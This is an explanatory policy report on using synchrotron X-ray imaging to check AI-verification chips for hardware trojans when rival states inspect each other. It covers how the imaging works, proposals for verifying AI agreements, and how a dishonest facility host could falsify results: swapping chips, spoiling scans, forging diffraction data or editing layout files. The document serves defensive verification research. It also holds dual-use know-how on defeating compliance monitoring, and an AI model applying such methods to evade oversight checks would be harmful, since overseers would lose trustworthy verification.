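# Trusting the X-ray imaging facility when rival states inspect each other's chips

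## How a synchrotron images a chip, and why rival states might rely on it

Governments that agree to limit or supervise the development of artificial intelligence (AI) will want to check that the other parties comply, and several proposals for doing so depend on computer chips. Some would build logging features into AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. Others would use separate verification chips to monitor or report compliance. In both cases, one state has to trust readings from hardware that a rival may have designed, manufactured or handled. That hardware could contain a trojan, a hidden malicious change to a chip's circuits, which might make a monitor under-report or shut it down on command.

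One way to look for a trojan is to image the chip's circuits and compare the image with the design. The sharpest images that leave the wiring intact come from synchrotrons, building-sized machines that use fast electrons to produce very bright X-rays. Most synchrotrons are national facilities, so two rivals must agree on one that belongs to either of them or to a third party, and at least one side will usually have reason to distrust it.

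The owner is the state whose chip is being inspected, together with its companies. The inspector is the state that wants assurance about the chip. The host runs the imaging facility and can be the owner, the inspector, both jointly or a third party. The inspector mainly needs integrity, which means the reported result must be true of the chip inspected. The owner mainly needs confidentiality, which means the inspection must reveal only what the two sides agreed. A dishonest host could compromise either. No published protocol appears to cover this arrangement, so the arguments for and against it have to come from imaging research, laboratory practice and arms control.

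### From chip to image

A chip is a thin slab of silicon with transistors on its surface and layers of metal wiring above them. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) puts the number of wiring layers in a modern processor at more than 15. The finest wires lie next to the silicon, and in the most advanced chips they are tens of nanometres apart (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The layout is the design file that gives the position of every wire and transistor.

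Companies that want to see inside a finished chip normally grind away one layer at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. This gives excellent resolution but destroys the chip. X-rays go much deeper than electrons, so they can record the layers in place. However, no existing X-ray lens can focus finely enough to show such small structures, as the physicist Mirko Holler explains in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. Ptychography does without the lens. A computer calculates the image from many overlapping diffraction patterns, the patterns that X-rays form on a detector after an object scatters them.

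A chip has to be prepared before it is imaged. For *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom*, Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2019) polished the silicon base of a chip 2.5 millimetres square down to a thickness of 20 micrometres (0.02 millimetres). In this literature, "non-destructive" means that the circuits survive, not that the chip can go straight back into service.

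The operators then tilt the chip so that the beam passes through its face at a slant, 61 degrees from the perpendicular according to USC Viterbi's *Groundbreaking Method Detects Defective Computer Chips* (2019). At that angle the beam crosses about twice the chip's thickness. Edge-on, it would have to cross millimetres of metal and silicon, but the X-rays in these experiments penetrate only about 30 micrometres. Imaging a flat object at a slant while turning it is called laminography.

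The beam has to be coherent, meaning that its waves travel in step. It lights up one small spot on the chip, where the wires scatter the X-rays, and a detector records the pattern the scattered waves make as they interfere. Levi and Aeppli explain how such a pattern can reveal position, using the example of two tiny objects inside a slit. The pattern from the slit combines with the pattern from the objects, and the combination shifts if the objects move, so it shows where they are. After each recording, a motorised stage moves the chip by less than the width of the beam, so that the next spot overlaps the last. When the stage has covered the whole field, it turns the chip slightly and the scan starts over. Holler and colleagues recorded 485 patterns at each of 2,872 orientations, close to 1.4 million in all, and nobody could recognise a circuit in this raw data.

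Reconstruction is the computation that turns the raw data into a three-dimensional image. It searches for the structure that best fits all the patterns, and the search can succeed because the overlapping spots record every part of the chip several times. Because the slant keeps the chip from ever turning edge-on, the detector never receives some of the information about its vertical structure. Holler and colleagues filled part of this gap with assumptions about the materials in the chip, but the vertical resolution was still lower than the horizontal. Some of the detail in a laminographic image therefore comes from what the analysts assume about chips in general.

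The last step is to lay the image over the layout, one layer at a time. A wire that appears in the image and not in the file needs an explanation, and so does one that is missing. (Certain trojans hardly alter the visible structure, a danger that *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) traces to the standard building blocks of chip design.)

The imaging needs huge numbers of coherent X-rays, which a synchrotron can supply. A hospital X-ray source emits in all directions, like a light bulb. A synchrotron accelerates electrons to almost the speed of light and bends their path with magnets, which makes them emit a narrow beam more like a laser pointer's. Even at a synchrotron, the supply of X-rays limits how fast the imaging can go. Smaller sources are improving, and Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) mentions laboratories that already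 use them for ptychography.

### The experiments at the Paul Scherrer Institute

Much of the evidence that X-ray imaging works on real chips comes from one synchrotron, the Swiss Light Source at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) near Zurich. PSI physicists worked with Anthony Levi's group at the University of Southern California.

For its first result, in 2017, the team used an Intel Pentium processor bought in a shop for about 50 dollars and made with what the industry calls a 22-nanometre process. The researchers cut out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide and turned it in the beam to produce a three-dimensional image with a resolution of 14.6 nanometres. According to IEEE Spectrum's *3D X-ray Tech for Easy Reverse Engineering of ICs*, the measurement took about 24 hours and the processing about another 24. The image showed the wires clearly, but the transistors were rather blurred. The paper,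 *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits* (2017), reports images of circuits with both known and unknown designs, so the method does not need the designer's help.

Dick James of TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, was impressed but had reservations. James told IEEE Spectrum that the industry was already getting ahead of the technique, and that it would suit older kinds of chip with larger features, including many in military and space equipment. This may be less of a drawback for arms control, because a verification chip doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing to be worth having, as an AI accelerator does. Two states could agree to build the verification chip with an older process because its wires would be easier to see.

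The other weakness of the 2017 method was that it required cutting a cylinder out of the chip. Holler and Guizar-Sicairos point out in *Pushing the capabilities of high-resolution X-ray 3D imaging* that this destroys the surrounding material and forces researchers to pick the spot before they have seen anything. To avoid cutting, they turned to laminography and spent about 15 months building an instrument that could hold a whole chip. In 2019 they published images of a chip made with a 16-nanometre process. A coarse scan with a resolution of 500 nanometres covered a square 0.3 millimetres on a side in 30 hours. A fine scan then covered a field 40 micrometres wide at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres, which took 60 hours.

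The team had marked the chip with a small platinum cross to be sure of finding the right place. The cross was invisible in the individual two-dimensional views and appeared only days later, in the three-dimensional reconstruction. Until then, even the people running the machine could not confirm that they had measured the intended part of the chip.

The same work included a test close to what an inspector would do. The researchers put a small flaw into the design file for the wiring layer nearest the silicon and compared the altered file with their image of the chip. Levi and Aeppli report that the mismatch was immediately obvious. This is good evidence that the image was sharp enough to expose a discrepancy of that size in that layer. It is weaker evidence that the technique would catch a trojan, because the researchers had planted the error themselves, and in the file rather than the chip.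 An adversary would alter the chip, in a place of its own choosing, and would try to make the change look ordinary. Levi nevertheless thought the technique could one day support a certification process for hardware that businesses and governments use, as USC Viterbi reported at the time.

Resolution then stayed at about the 2017 level for several years, until the PSI team noticed that shorter exposures gave sharper patterns because the beam had been wobbling. With a faster detector, they took many brief exposures at each spot and wrote an algorithm to sort them by the beam's position and add up only those that belonged together. In 2024 this brought the resolution to 4 nanometres, enough to show the smallest structures in a processor that Flaherty, in *4nm 3D chip X-ray sets world record*, identifies as AMD's. The sample, however, was a fragment less than 5 micrometres across, which the team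 had cut from the chip with an ion beam. For an intact chip, which was imaged in a different experiment, the relevant figure is 19 nanometres until someone publishes a better one.

### Speed, and the newer machines

A square centimetre contains 62,500 fields, each 40 micrometres square. At the 2019 rate of 60 hours per field, imaging them all would occupy the instrument for 3.75 million hours, or about 430 years, so somebody must choose which regions to image.

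Physics Today reported that the upgrade of the Swiss Light Source could in theory cut the 4-nanometre measurement from 40 hours to one. If the 2019 scan sped up by the same factor, covering the square centimetre would still take more than ten years. Levi and Aeppli hoped that better sources and X-ray optics would eventually multiply the flux, the number of X-rays arriving per second, by 10,000, which would cut the time to about 16 days. They also expected to survey the whole square centimetre at 250 nanometres in under 30 hours. That survey would miss the finest wires but would help decide where to look more closely.

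Nobody has shown such speeds on a chip yet. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), who include the main researchers behind the work at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI), write in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that methods like theirs are too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They propose to save time by using the fact that chips are built in flat layers, which makes some measurements more informative than others. Their beamline (the station where a synchrotron's X-rays reach the experiment) is not yet back to full strength. *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, 2026) describes entirely new optics for it, but in mid-2026 PSI still listed the beam's strength as yet to be determined because it had to postpone installing mirrors.

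The United States and China now both run synchrotrons of the newest type. The Advanced Photon Source, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, has completed an upgrade that cost 815 million dollars. The laboratory's announcement in Photonics Online, *Argonne Celebrates Successful Completion Of The Advanced Photon Source Upgrade* (2026), describes it as the brightest synchrotron X-ray source in the world. One of its new instruments, described in *The PtychoProbe Beamline*, was due to open to users in mid-2026. It can map an area 10 millimetres square in two dimensions, and its target resolution approaches one nanometre. China's High Energy Photon Source, outside Beijing, began trial operation in December 2025. *HEPS* (Lu and Lu, 2026) reports that it had supported 222 experiments from 91 institutions by mid-February. It has since issued its first official call for proposals. Dong, Zhou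 and colleagues (2026) resolved details below 8 nanometres there, as described in *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections*, though on a flat test pattern and in two dimensions.

Although none of this amounts to a three-dimensional image of an intact chip, it suggests that within a few years the two states most likely to need such images of each other's hardware will each be able to make them domestically. Neither would have an obvious reason to trust the other's images.

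### What proposals for AI agreements ask for

Proposals for verifying AI agreements already include checking finished chips against their designs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors evaluate a chip's design and then confirm that a few randomly selected chips from the factory match it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) instead describes inspectors visiting the factory to check whether it is producing chips in line with the agreement.

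The fullest treatment is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND. They see the greatest need for hardware checks where the inspector does not trust a chip's supplier and the inspected state operates the chip, as with AI accelerators that have built-in monitoring. For separate monitoring devices, the inspector may have easier options, such as buying from a trusted supplier or running the same computation on devices from several suppliers. Where a check is necessary, they suggest taking a random sample of chips, removing the layers, scanning each layer and verifying the circuits, but they mark all of these steps as technically ambitious.

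Baker and colleagues distinguish three questions: whether the manufactured chip matches the layout that the owner supplied, whether that layout matches the netlist (the list of components and connections that the owner says it implements) with nothing added, and whether the declared design is itself free of backdoors. Much research on hardware security considers only attacks by the factory or the assembler and trusts the designer's file. Between rival states the designer is also a suspect, so a perfect match with the layout answers only the first question, because a trojan that the designer drew into the file will appear in the chip exactly where the file puts it. An X-ray image can help with the other two questions only by providing a reliable record of the circuit for others to analyse, and Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to a declared design as an open research challenge.

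The number of chips inspectors need to sample depends on who did the tampering. If the trojan is in the design, every chip carries it and one chip is enough. If a factory altered one chip in a hundred, inspectors would need to draw about 300 at random to have a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one, and would still have to image the right part of it. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by scanning only certain components, such as the module that holds a chip's secret keys. They also suggest that inspectors could take one copy of the chip for each layer, strip each copy down to a different layer and scan them all at once. This method combines images of many chips into one picture on the assumption that the chips are alike, which would be false if a saboteur had altered only some of them.

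In this proposal, Baker and colleagues would use electron microscopes rather than synchrotrons. Electron microscopes are much easier to obtain, and since only a sample of chips would be inspected, losing those chips to delayering may be acceptable. The case for X-rays is therefore an inference, and it is strongest when few chips can be spared or when the two sides expect to dispute the result. A chip survives being imaged at a synchrotron, so anyone who doubts the result can ask to see the same wires again, which delayering would make impossible.

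To get that benefit, the states must depend on whoever runs the machine. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, an essay on building chips that users can verify, asks why anyone who does not analyse a chip personally should trust the third party who does. Baker and colleagues compare verification by the rival state with verification by an outsider. The inspected state may more readily trust an outsider not to steal information or tamper with equipment, but outsiders would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. To image chips, they would also need a synchrotron.

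## Where a host could falsify the result

Accuracy is how closely an image reproduces whatever was in the beam. Integrity also requires the reported result to be true of the chip that the two sides agreed to inspect. An honest laboratory can report a chip as clean because its image was too coarse to show the trojan. A published resolution, such as the 18.9 nanometres that Holler and colleagues reached in 2019, helps the inspector judge how much such a laboratory might miss, but not whether a dishonest host swapped the chip and accurately imaged the wrong one.

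Arms control specialists call the corresponding check authentication. Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, defines it as the process by which the monitoring side gains confidence that the reported characteristics of an item reflect its true state. Marleau adds that the inspector wants to know that a relevant measurement took place at all. Tolk (2007) puts the weight on the equipment, which must work as specified and be free of modifications that would compromise the result. A chip inspection needs both, since an unmodified machine gives a faithful picture of whatever somebody puts into it. (In that literature "host" means the inspected country. At a synchrotron the host may be either side.)

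### What each host would gain

A paper from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) assumes that both sides of a nuclear inspection generally share an interest in correct results. That is reasonable for an owner with nothing to hide, but an owner that has put a trojan into its own verification chip wants the inspection to show a clean one. If that owner also runs the synchrotron, it controls most of the evidence.

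An inspecting state that hosts the facility could fake evidence of a trojan in a rival's chip to justify rejecting the chips or leaving the agreement. The host would know the evidence was false, so the forgery would be meant for other governments and the public. The chip's owner might struggle to refute it, because a factory could have altered the chip without the owner's knowledge.

Either side might prefer a result that nobody can settle. The owner's chips could keep running during a long technical dispute, and the inspector could use the doubt to seek more access. Baker and colleagues list steps that could follow an ambiguous finding, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks, which might end with the inspector reading the other side's code. In extreme cases, the inspector could demand that computing clusters be switched off in the meantime.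 These are sensible responses to real suspicion, but they also mean that an inspector that hosts the facility could benefit from a finding well short of proof.

### Getting the right chip into the beam

An owner who can choose which chip is imaged will send a clean one, so the inspector should draw the sample, preferably from chips already in use. Where imaging destroys the chip, *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends combining imaging with "cut-and-choose", in which the owner hands over several supposedly identical chips and the inspector picks at random which to take apart and which to use. If the inspector takes apart nine chips out of ten, a single doctored chip has a one-in-ten chance of escaping. X-ray ptychography leaves the circuits intact, so in principle the inspector could image the same chip that goes into service.

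Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, raises two objections to sending chips to a synchrotron. The first is the gap between "time of check" and "time of use". The user may end up with a different chip from the one the laboratory checked, either because the laboratory examined only a representative sample or because somebody swapped the chip afterwards. The second is the "evil courier", who could tamper with a chip on its way to a facility such as the Swiss Light Source or on its way back. Huang also had practical reasons to distrust appearances, having opened memory cards of the same brand and capacity and found many different chips inside.

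Huang was writing for individuals who want to trust nobody and have no guards to send. Carrying the chip by hand avoids the courier problem, as Huang concedes, and two governments could send delegations with it in a box that both have sealed. It is harder to ensure that the chips in use match what was imaged. A chip polished thin enough for the beam may never return to service, in which case it would serve only as a sample of other chips of the same design, as a chip destroyed during inspection does. If engineers did repackage it, both sides would have to keep track of it for the rest of its working life.

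Nuclear arms control offers a model for protecting the record of a chip's history. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a "Warhead Passport", which chains together cryptographic commitments over a warhead's life. Each commitment hides a record but prevents whoever made it from changing it later. A similar passport for chips would stop either side from rewriting the history, though it couldn't prove that the chip being inspected is the one in the record.

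The host's best opportunity to swap the chip is probably during mounting, when technicians have to polish it and fix it to a holder. A clean chip from the same production line will look just like the one it replaces, and the host can then carry out every other step honestly. *Know Your Enemy* (2018), a study of attacks on medical scanners, describes an equivalent attack in a hospital, in which the attacker attaches unaltered images to the wrong patient.

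The inspector's mark on the chip, or a record of the chip's natural irregularities, could expose the swap. Checking might be slow, as it was with the platinum cross in the 2019 experiment. Huang's own technique would be quicker. It uses a modified digital camera and infrared light to see through the back of a chip, with a resolution of about a micrometre. Comparing pictures from before and after the journey should reveal a substitute whose large blocks are arranged differently, but probably not a near-perfect copy.

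### From the beam to the verdict

The motorised stage determines which part of the chip the beam scans. To pass off one region as another, the host would need to move the stage to a position other than the one logged, and the two regions would have to look alike. Some parts of a chip do look alike, especially in memory. A coarser scan of the surrounding area would reveal the substitution if it included recognisable landmarks.

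A host that wants an inconclusive result can get one without forging data. A poorly aligned beam or a vibrating stage will blur the finest wires, and the laboratory can then truthfully report that the image is inconclusive. Repeating the scan would show whether the blur persists, but might not show what caused it.

Falsifying the detector's output is harder. The host would have to replace the real diffraction patterns with fake ones that match the peculiarities of the real beam. The fakes would also have to agree with each other, because neighbouring scanned spots on the chip overlap. Contradictions between patterns from overlapping spots would be the most likely sign of forgery. These difficulties would deter an amateur more than a state, since a laboratory that reconstructs structures from diffraction patterns also knows how to calculate the patterns from a structure.

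A host could alter the data once they are in storage. Processing took about a day even for the small 2017 sample, so a host with sole access to the files has at least that long to change them. The inspector can detect any later change by receiving a cryptographic hash of each pattern as the detector records it. The reconstruction can also add or remove detail, through its assumptions or altered code, but anyone who holds the raw data can run it again.

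A host could falsify the comparison by altering the chip's layout file instead of the X-ray image. The flaw that researchers planted in a design file in 2019 shows how effective that would be. Secret edits to the file could make a sound chip look tampered with, or make a trojan look like part of the design. To prevent this, the owner could give both sides a fingerprint of the layout before anyone selects a chip.

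Finally, a host could carry out every earlier step properly and then report a false result. An inspector with a copy of the image would notice. But the image may contain secrets that the chip's owner refuses to release, in which case the inspector might receive only "match" or "no match".

### What happened when researchers falsified CT scans

Hospitals provide the closest evidence of how well experts recognise doctored three-dimensional X-ray images. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues trained two neural networks on a public collection of 888 lung scans, one to add tumours and one to remove them. Their program cuts a small cube out of a scan, repaints its middle to match the surrounding tissue and pastes it back.

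Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, first diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing the purpose of the experiment. The program had added tumours to 30 scans and removed them from another 30. The remaining 20 were authentic, and half of them showed cancer. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99 per cent of the patients with added tumours and declared 94 per cent of those with removed tumours healthy. An AI screening model did no better. The radiologists were then told about the attack and given 20 more scans. They still misdiagnosed 60 per cent of the added tumours and 87 per cent of the removed ones (the figures in the paper's results section are 70 and 90 per cent).

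Crude forgeries were easier to detect. When Mirsky and colleagues pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans, one of the radiologists spotted every fake, but also called three of ten authentic scans fake. The team also covertly connected a device to a CT scanner in a working hospital and altered scans as they crossed the network. The supplier of the hospital's image-management software told them that encrypting this traffic was not common practice.

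Forgery has since become easier. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) report in *MedForge* that image editors that follow written instructions can now add or remove signs of disease in authentic scans. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test with 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them generated by AI. When the radiologists were asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41 per cent spontaneously identified AI-generated images. Once they knew that fakes were present, they told real from fake with 75 per cent accuracy on average, and experience made no difference. The fakes were flat images that AI had made from scratch, so the figures do not apply directly to edited three-dimensional scans.

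Software can detect some manipulated scans. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes a set of 8,577 manipulated lung scans and reports that detectors trained on it could find and locate the changes, sometimes even when the test images differed from the training images. But in *HexMIL*, Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) find that existing detectors generalise poorly to forgeries from programs they were not trained on. The team's own detector does better. They also note that one recent method detects added tumours well but struggles with removed ones, because the repainted area closely resembles healthy tissue.

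If the comparison with chips holds, it favours the owner-host, because hiding a trojan resembles removing a tumour. The owner-host would also have an advantage over the medical forger, because the chip's layout file shows exactly what the clean version should look like, and no such file exists for a patient's lungs. But the radiologists saw only finished scans. An inspector could ask for the raw data, in which a forger would have to keep far more consistent.

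To protect medical images from tampering, RSNA recommends the standard remedy of attaching cryptographic signatures at the moment of capture. This protects a hospital from intruders, but a dishonest host would control the signing equipment and could sign its own forgery.

### Chips inside the detector

The detector, stage controls and computers all contain chips, any of which might contain a trojan. Inspecting those chips at another synchrotron would raise the same problem, because that facility's equipment contains chips too.

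*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about monitoring data centres, advises states never to trust chips they did not make and assemble at home, even after inspection. It argues that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Taken literally, this advice would make imaging a rival's chips pointless, since no image could make them acceptable.

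The circularity may better explain how a scan could fail than how it could produce a convincing forgery, at least if the host's own computers are not involved in the deception. A trojan in a verification chip might only have to shut the chip down on command. To forge a scan, a trojan in a detector would have to recognise the region in view and then replace a large number of patterns consistently. That would be hard for a hidden circuit to do without outside help, and spoiling the data would be much easier.

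Designers of nuclear inspection equipment have tried to divide control of the electronics. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes an instrument in which the inspected country supplies the hardware that processes sensitive data and the inspector supplies the firmware, the built-in program that runs on it. The inspector still needs assurance that this firmware is really running. Baker and colleagues point out that malicious firmware can report false information about itself, and that ruling this out may require stripping and scanning the memory that stores it, which is itself a form of chip inspection.

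For a synchrotron, the more useful idea in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* may be the optical splitter. The simplest kind is a set of glass fibres fused together, which copies a stream of light without any circuitry. If the detector sent its data out by fibre, a splitter on that line would give the inspector's computer the same raw data as the host's, at the same moment. The host could then no longer alter stored data unnoticed, and the inspector would only have to suspect the detector and whatever came before it. But the inspector would also hold data from which it could reconstruct the owner's design.

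### Surprise, reference objects and continuous watch

Inspectors could also make forgery harder by giving the host less time to prepare. There seems to be no published procedure for doing this with chip images, so its value has to be inferred from other fields. The nearest model is a cryptographic protocol in Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. One party prepares two encrypted versions of a computation, and the other chooses at random which one to open and check, but only after receiving both. If one version is false, the check has an even chance of finding it.

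At a synchrotron, the two sides would first seal the chip on its holder and fix the fingerprint of the layout. The inspector would then name the regions to scan and the order of the angles, so a host that had prepared false data for one region would be caught by a request for another. Surprise doesn't help if the host has substituted a clean twin for the chip, because every region of the twin would look clean. It also helps little if the host can keep the data for days, because the host can then forge the data after the inspector has chosen. Surprise therefore depends on secure custody of the chip and on an immediate copy or fingerprint of the data. Where the inspector is the host, the owner should have the same right, for example to demand a second scan of an alleged trojan from angles it chooses.

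A reference object would test the machine during the scan itself. The inspector could make a small pattern of known dimensions, keep the details secret and mount it beside the chip. If the pattern came out correctly, the beam, stage, detector and reconstruction must have worked well enough to show features of that size. It would say less about honesty, because a forger can leave the reference alone and alter only the chip, much as the CT program repainted one small cube and left the rest of the scan untouched. Placing the pattern over the circuits would mix its signal with theirs. A forger would then have to work out the pattern before changing anything, and an immediate fingerprint of the data would leave no time for that. (Blind test chips, whose condition the laboratory does not know, would test the entire chain.)

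Seals and surveillance have to cover what the image cannot. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with on-site checks. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes seals as a helpful layer that probably cannot stop a highly capable state on their own, so it also assumes cameras, sensors or even guards of diverse backgrounds. Inspecting a chip is a fairly small job, because two teams could watch one object in one building for a few days, whereas a data centre needs watching for years. But people cannot stay beside the chip while the X-rays are on, so the inspector would then have to rely on cameras, which contain chips of their own.

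### Whether a host would fear exposure

None of these measures makes cheating impossible, so their value depends on whether the host fears getting caught. Aumann and Lindell use the term "covert adversary" for a party that will break the rules if it can do so unnoticed. They measure protection by a deterrence factor, the minimum probability that the honest side detects an attempt to cheat. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies the idea to rival states and notes that the defender has the advantage, because a covert cheat has to stay hidden every time. If each inspection had only a 10 per cent chance of detecting cheating, a host that cheated in 20 independent inspections would have about a 12 per cent chance of never being caught.

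The probability of detection needed to deter cheating depends on the stakes. Let H be the value of behaving honestly, C the value of cheating successfully and F the value of getting caught. Asharov and Orlandi show in *Calling out Cheaters* that honesty is the better choice if the probability of detection is greater than (C − H) / (C − F). If honesty is worth 0, successful cheating 10 and getting caught −10, the threshold is 50 per cent. If getting caught is worth −90 instead, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. But if a hidden trojan is worth 90 and getting caught only −10, it rises to 90 per cent. A trojan that could disable a rival's monitoring at a decisive moment might well be worth that much, and a state that already intends to leave the agreement has little to lose from getting caught.

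How much a host loses by being exposed depends on who believes the accusation. Asharov and Orlandi observe that when one party says the other cheated, an outsider cannot tell whether the accusation is true or an attempt to frame an innocent party. They want protocols to produce evidence that anyone can check and nobody can fake. At a synchrotron, two contradictory sets of raw data, both signed by the host, might come close to that standard, but a host that swaps the chip leaves no such evidence.

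When one side questions the other, a cheat who sees an awkward question coming can break off. One solution is to make the cheat supply answers to every possible question in advance, without learning which one the other side will read. A synchrotron has no equivalent, because the stage must move to the chosen region, so the host learns the choice before the first exposure. The host could then fake a breakdown to avoid imaging that region.

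Breakdowns are a weak point in the theory of deterrence. Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol almost never accuse an honest party, because otherwise a cheat can blame an anomaly. They consider a computer crash a poor excuse, as a computer can save its work and resume. Faults in an X-ray experiment are more plausible excuses. At the Paul Scherrer Institute, some of the leading specialists in the field long failed to notice that the beam was wobbling, though they had every reason to want sharper images. An inspector could hardly treat one blurred scan as proof of sabotage. A state with its own synchrotron could also practise in private until the faults it caused looked ordinary.

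*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends studying typical false alarms beforehand and agreeing on an investigation that ends with a finding of error or malice. A reference object would help, because a fault in the beam should blur the reference as well as the chip. Baker and colleagues add the option of partial penalties, so that a state cannot get away with a long series of ambiguous incidents.

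The two sides would also have to agree on what happens to a chip after a failed scan. If the chip must stay out of service, a host that owns it gains nothing by spoiling the data, but a host that is inspecting it could block its rival's chips through repeated breakdowns. If the chip may go into service anyway, a host that owns it benefits from breakdowns. The rule should therefore depend on whether the owner or the inspector runs the machine.

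## What an image gives away, and how a match could be confirmed without showing the design

Most safeguards against a dishonest host give the inspector more data, such as a live copy of the diffraction patterns or a second scan from new angles. That data also reveals more of the owner's design, so an owner may refuse these safeguards even if the chip is clean. According to Harack (2026) in *AI Verification*, states fear that rivals will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies fear that competitors will acquire the insights that keep them ahead.

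### What an image shows

After the 2019 experiment, Levi told USC Viterbi that most of a chip's intelligence lies in its wiring and that "hiding intellectual property in a chip is over". Wires join transistors into logic gates, and gates into larger blocks such as memories and arithmetic units. An engineer with a complete wiring diagram can therefore work out what the chip does and how to copy it.

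An image of a verification chip's wiring would also help a saboteur, because it shows where the chip stores its secret keys and which wires to cut or probe. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) want stored data to be safe from scanning equipment, since anyone with a stolen key could forge the chip's reports. If inspectors sample chips already in use, the owner should cancel those chips' keys first.

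An image also contains evidence about the foundry, the company that manufactured the chip. Levi and Aeppli imaged small cylinders from several companies' chips and found fingerprint-like details that revealed much about how each chip was made. They could see flaws in the connections between layers and roughness where the copper meets its insulation. They expect better instruments to identify the materials too, which in a 16-nanometre chip include copper, aluminium, tungsten and metal-silicon compounds. The foundry and the designer are often different companies, sometimes in different countries, so the owner's government may be unable to consent for everyone whose secrets are in the chip.

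Levi's claim about the end of secrecy looks premature for a large AI accelerator. At the 2019 rate, a fine scan of Nvidia's H100, which has an area of about 814 square millimetres, would take about 3,500 years. Two months of continuous scanning would cover one part in 20,000. Even with the 10,000-fold increase in X-rays that Levi and Aeppli hope for, each chip would take about four months to scan.

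However, an accelerator repeats the same processing core many times, and a thief needs only one copy. Imaging one square millimetre would take a little over four years at the 2019 rate, but less than four hours after the hoped-for increase. Levi also claims that a scan can identify how and where a chip was made. A single field may be enough for this, because the foundry uses the same process across the whole chip. The owner could therefore lose manufacturing secrets in the first few days, with nearly all of the chip still unchecked.

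For a chip on open sale, a synchrotron image adds little to what a rival could find out anyway. Any state with an electron microscope can buy the chip and take it apart, as TechInsights does commercially. The loss is greatest for chips that the owner never lets out of its control.

### Who sees the data, and which rules apply

An owner can't keep the facility's staff away from the data. Beamline scientists align the instrument, watch the first patterns arrive and often help with the reconstruction, as PSI's physicists did in the work with Levi's group. Computing staff manage storage and backups. Any of these people, or an intruder in the network, could copy the data.

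Facilities wrote their data policies with academics and companies in mind. Publicly funded synchrotrons generally give free beamtime to researchers who intend to publish, and many release the raw data after an embargo, commonly three years. A company that wants secrecy can usually pay for beamtime and keep the results, although it still has to describe the sample for a safety review. A chip inspection would need this paid access or a special agreement, because the free route could eventually put data about the owner's chip in a public archive. But paid access mainly protects a company from its competitors, and offers little protection from the government that funds the facility and makes the laws governing the contract.

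Export rules may cause trouble even if everyone at the facility is honest. US regulations control technology as well as goods, including information needed to develop or produce certain advanced chips. Releasing such information to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States, and letting that person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology can count as a release. Published information is generally exempt from the US rules. China's export control law also covers technical data. Whether an image of a chip's wiring falls under these rules would depend on the chip and on how much the image shows. Two governments that agreed to inspections would be wise to issue licences or exemptions in advance, because a company could otherwise break its own country's law by cooperating.

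### Why a partial view may not be enough

Seeing more of the chip helps the inspector judge it but reveals more of the owner's design. An inspector needs the full image and the layout, not just a "match" or "no match" result, to ask why a wire runs from the key store towards an apparently unused contact. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors may need to run numerous tests throughout the design process. For a leading AI accelerator, this would bring a rival state's experts close to the design work.

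Nuclear arms control gives some reason for optimism. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study by the RAND paper's lead author, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and accepted on-site inspections. Baker concludes that secrecy concerns would be manageable for AI chips too, if someone first develops secure hardware inspection methods that protect private information.

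That condition has been hard to meet for warheads. The treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly dealt with missiles and bombers, partly because nobody could examine a warhead without learning how to build one. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) write that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another state. Physicists' methods for inspecting warheads are therefore experimental, but they are the closest available models for inspecting a secret chip.

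### Authentication and certification

Authentication assures the inspector that the instrument's results can be trusted. The owner also needs assurance that the instrument will not leak secrets. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) calls this certification. The two are hard to combine because an owner left alone with the instrument before the inspection could rig the result, while an inspector left alone with it could hide a recorder inside.

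Kowitt and colleagues describe a procedure for portable equipment. The inspector supplies several copies of the instrument, and the owner takes all but two of them apart to look for tampering. The two sides then use the remaining pair interchangeably. If the inspector supplied ten copies and had tampered with two, the chance that the owner would leave those two intact is one in 45.

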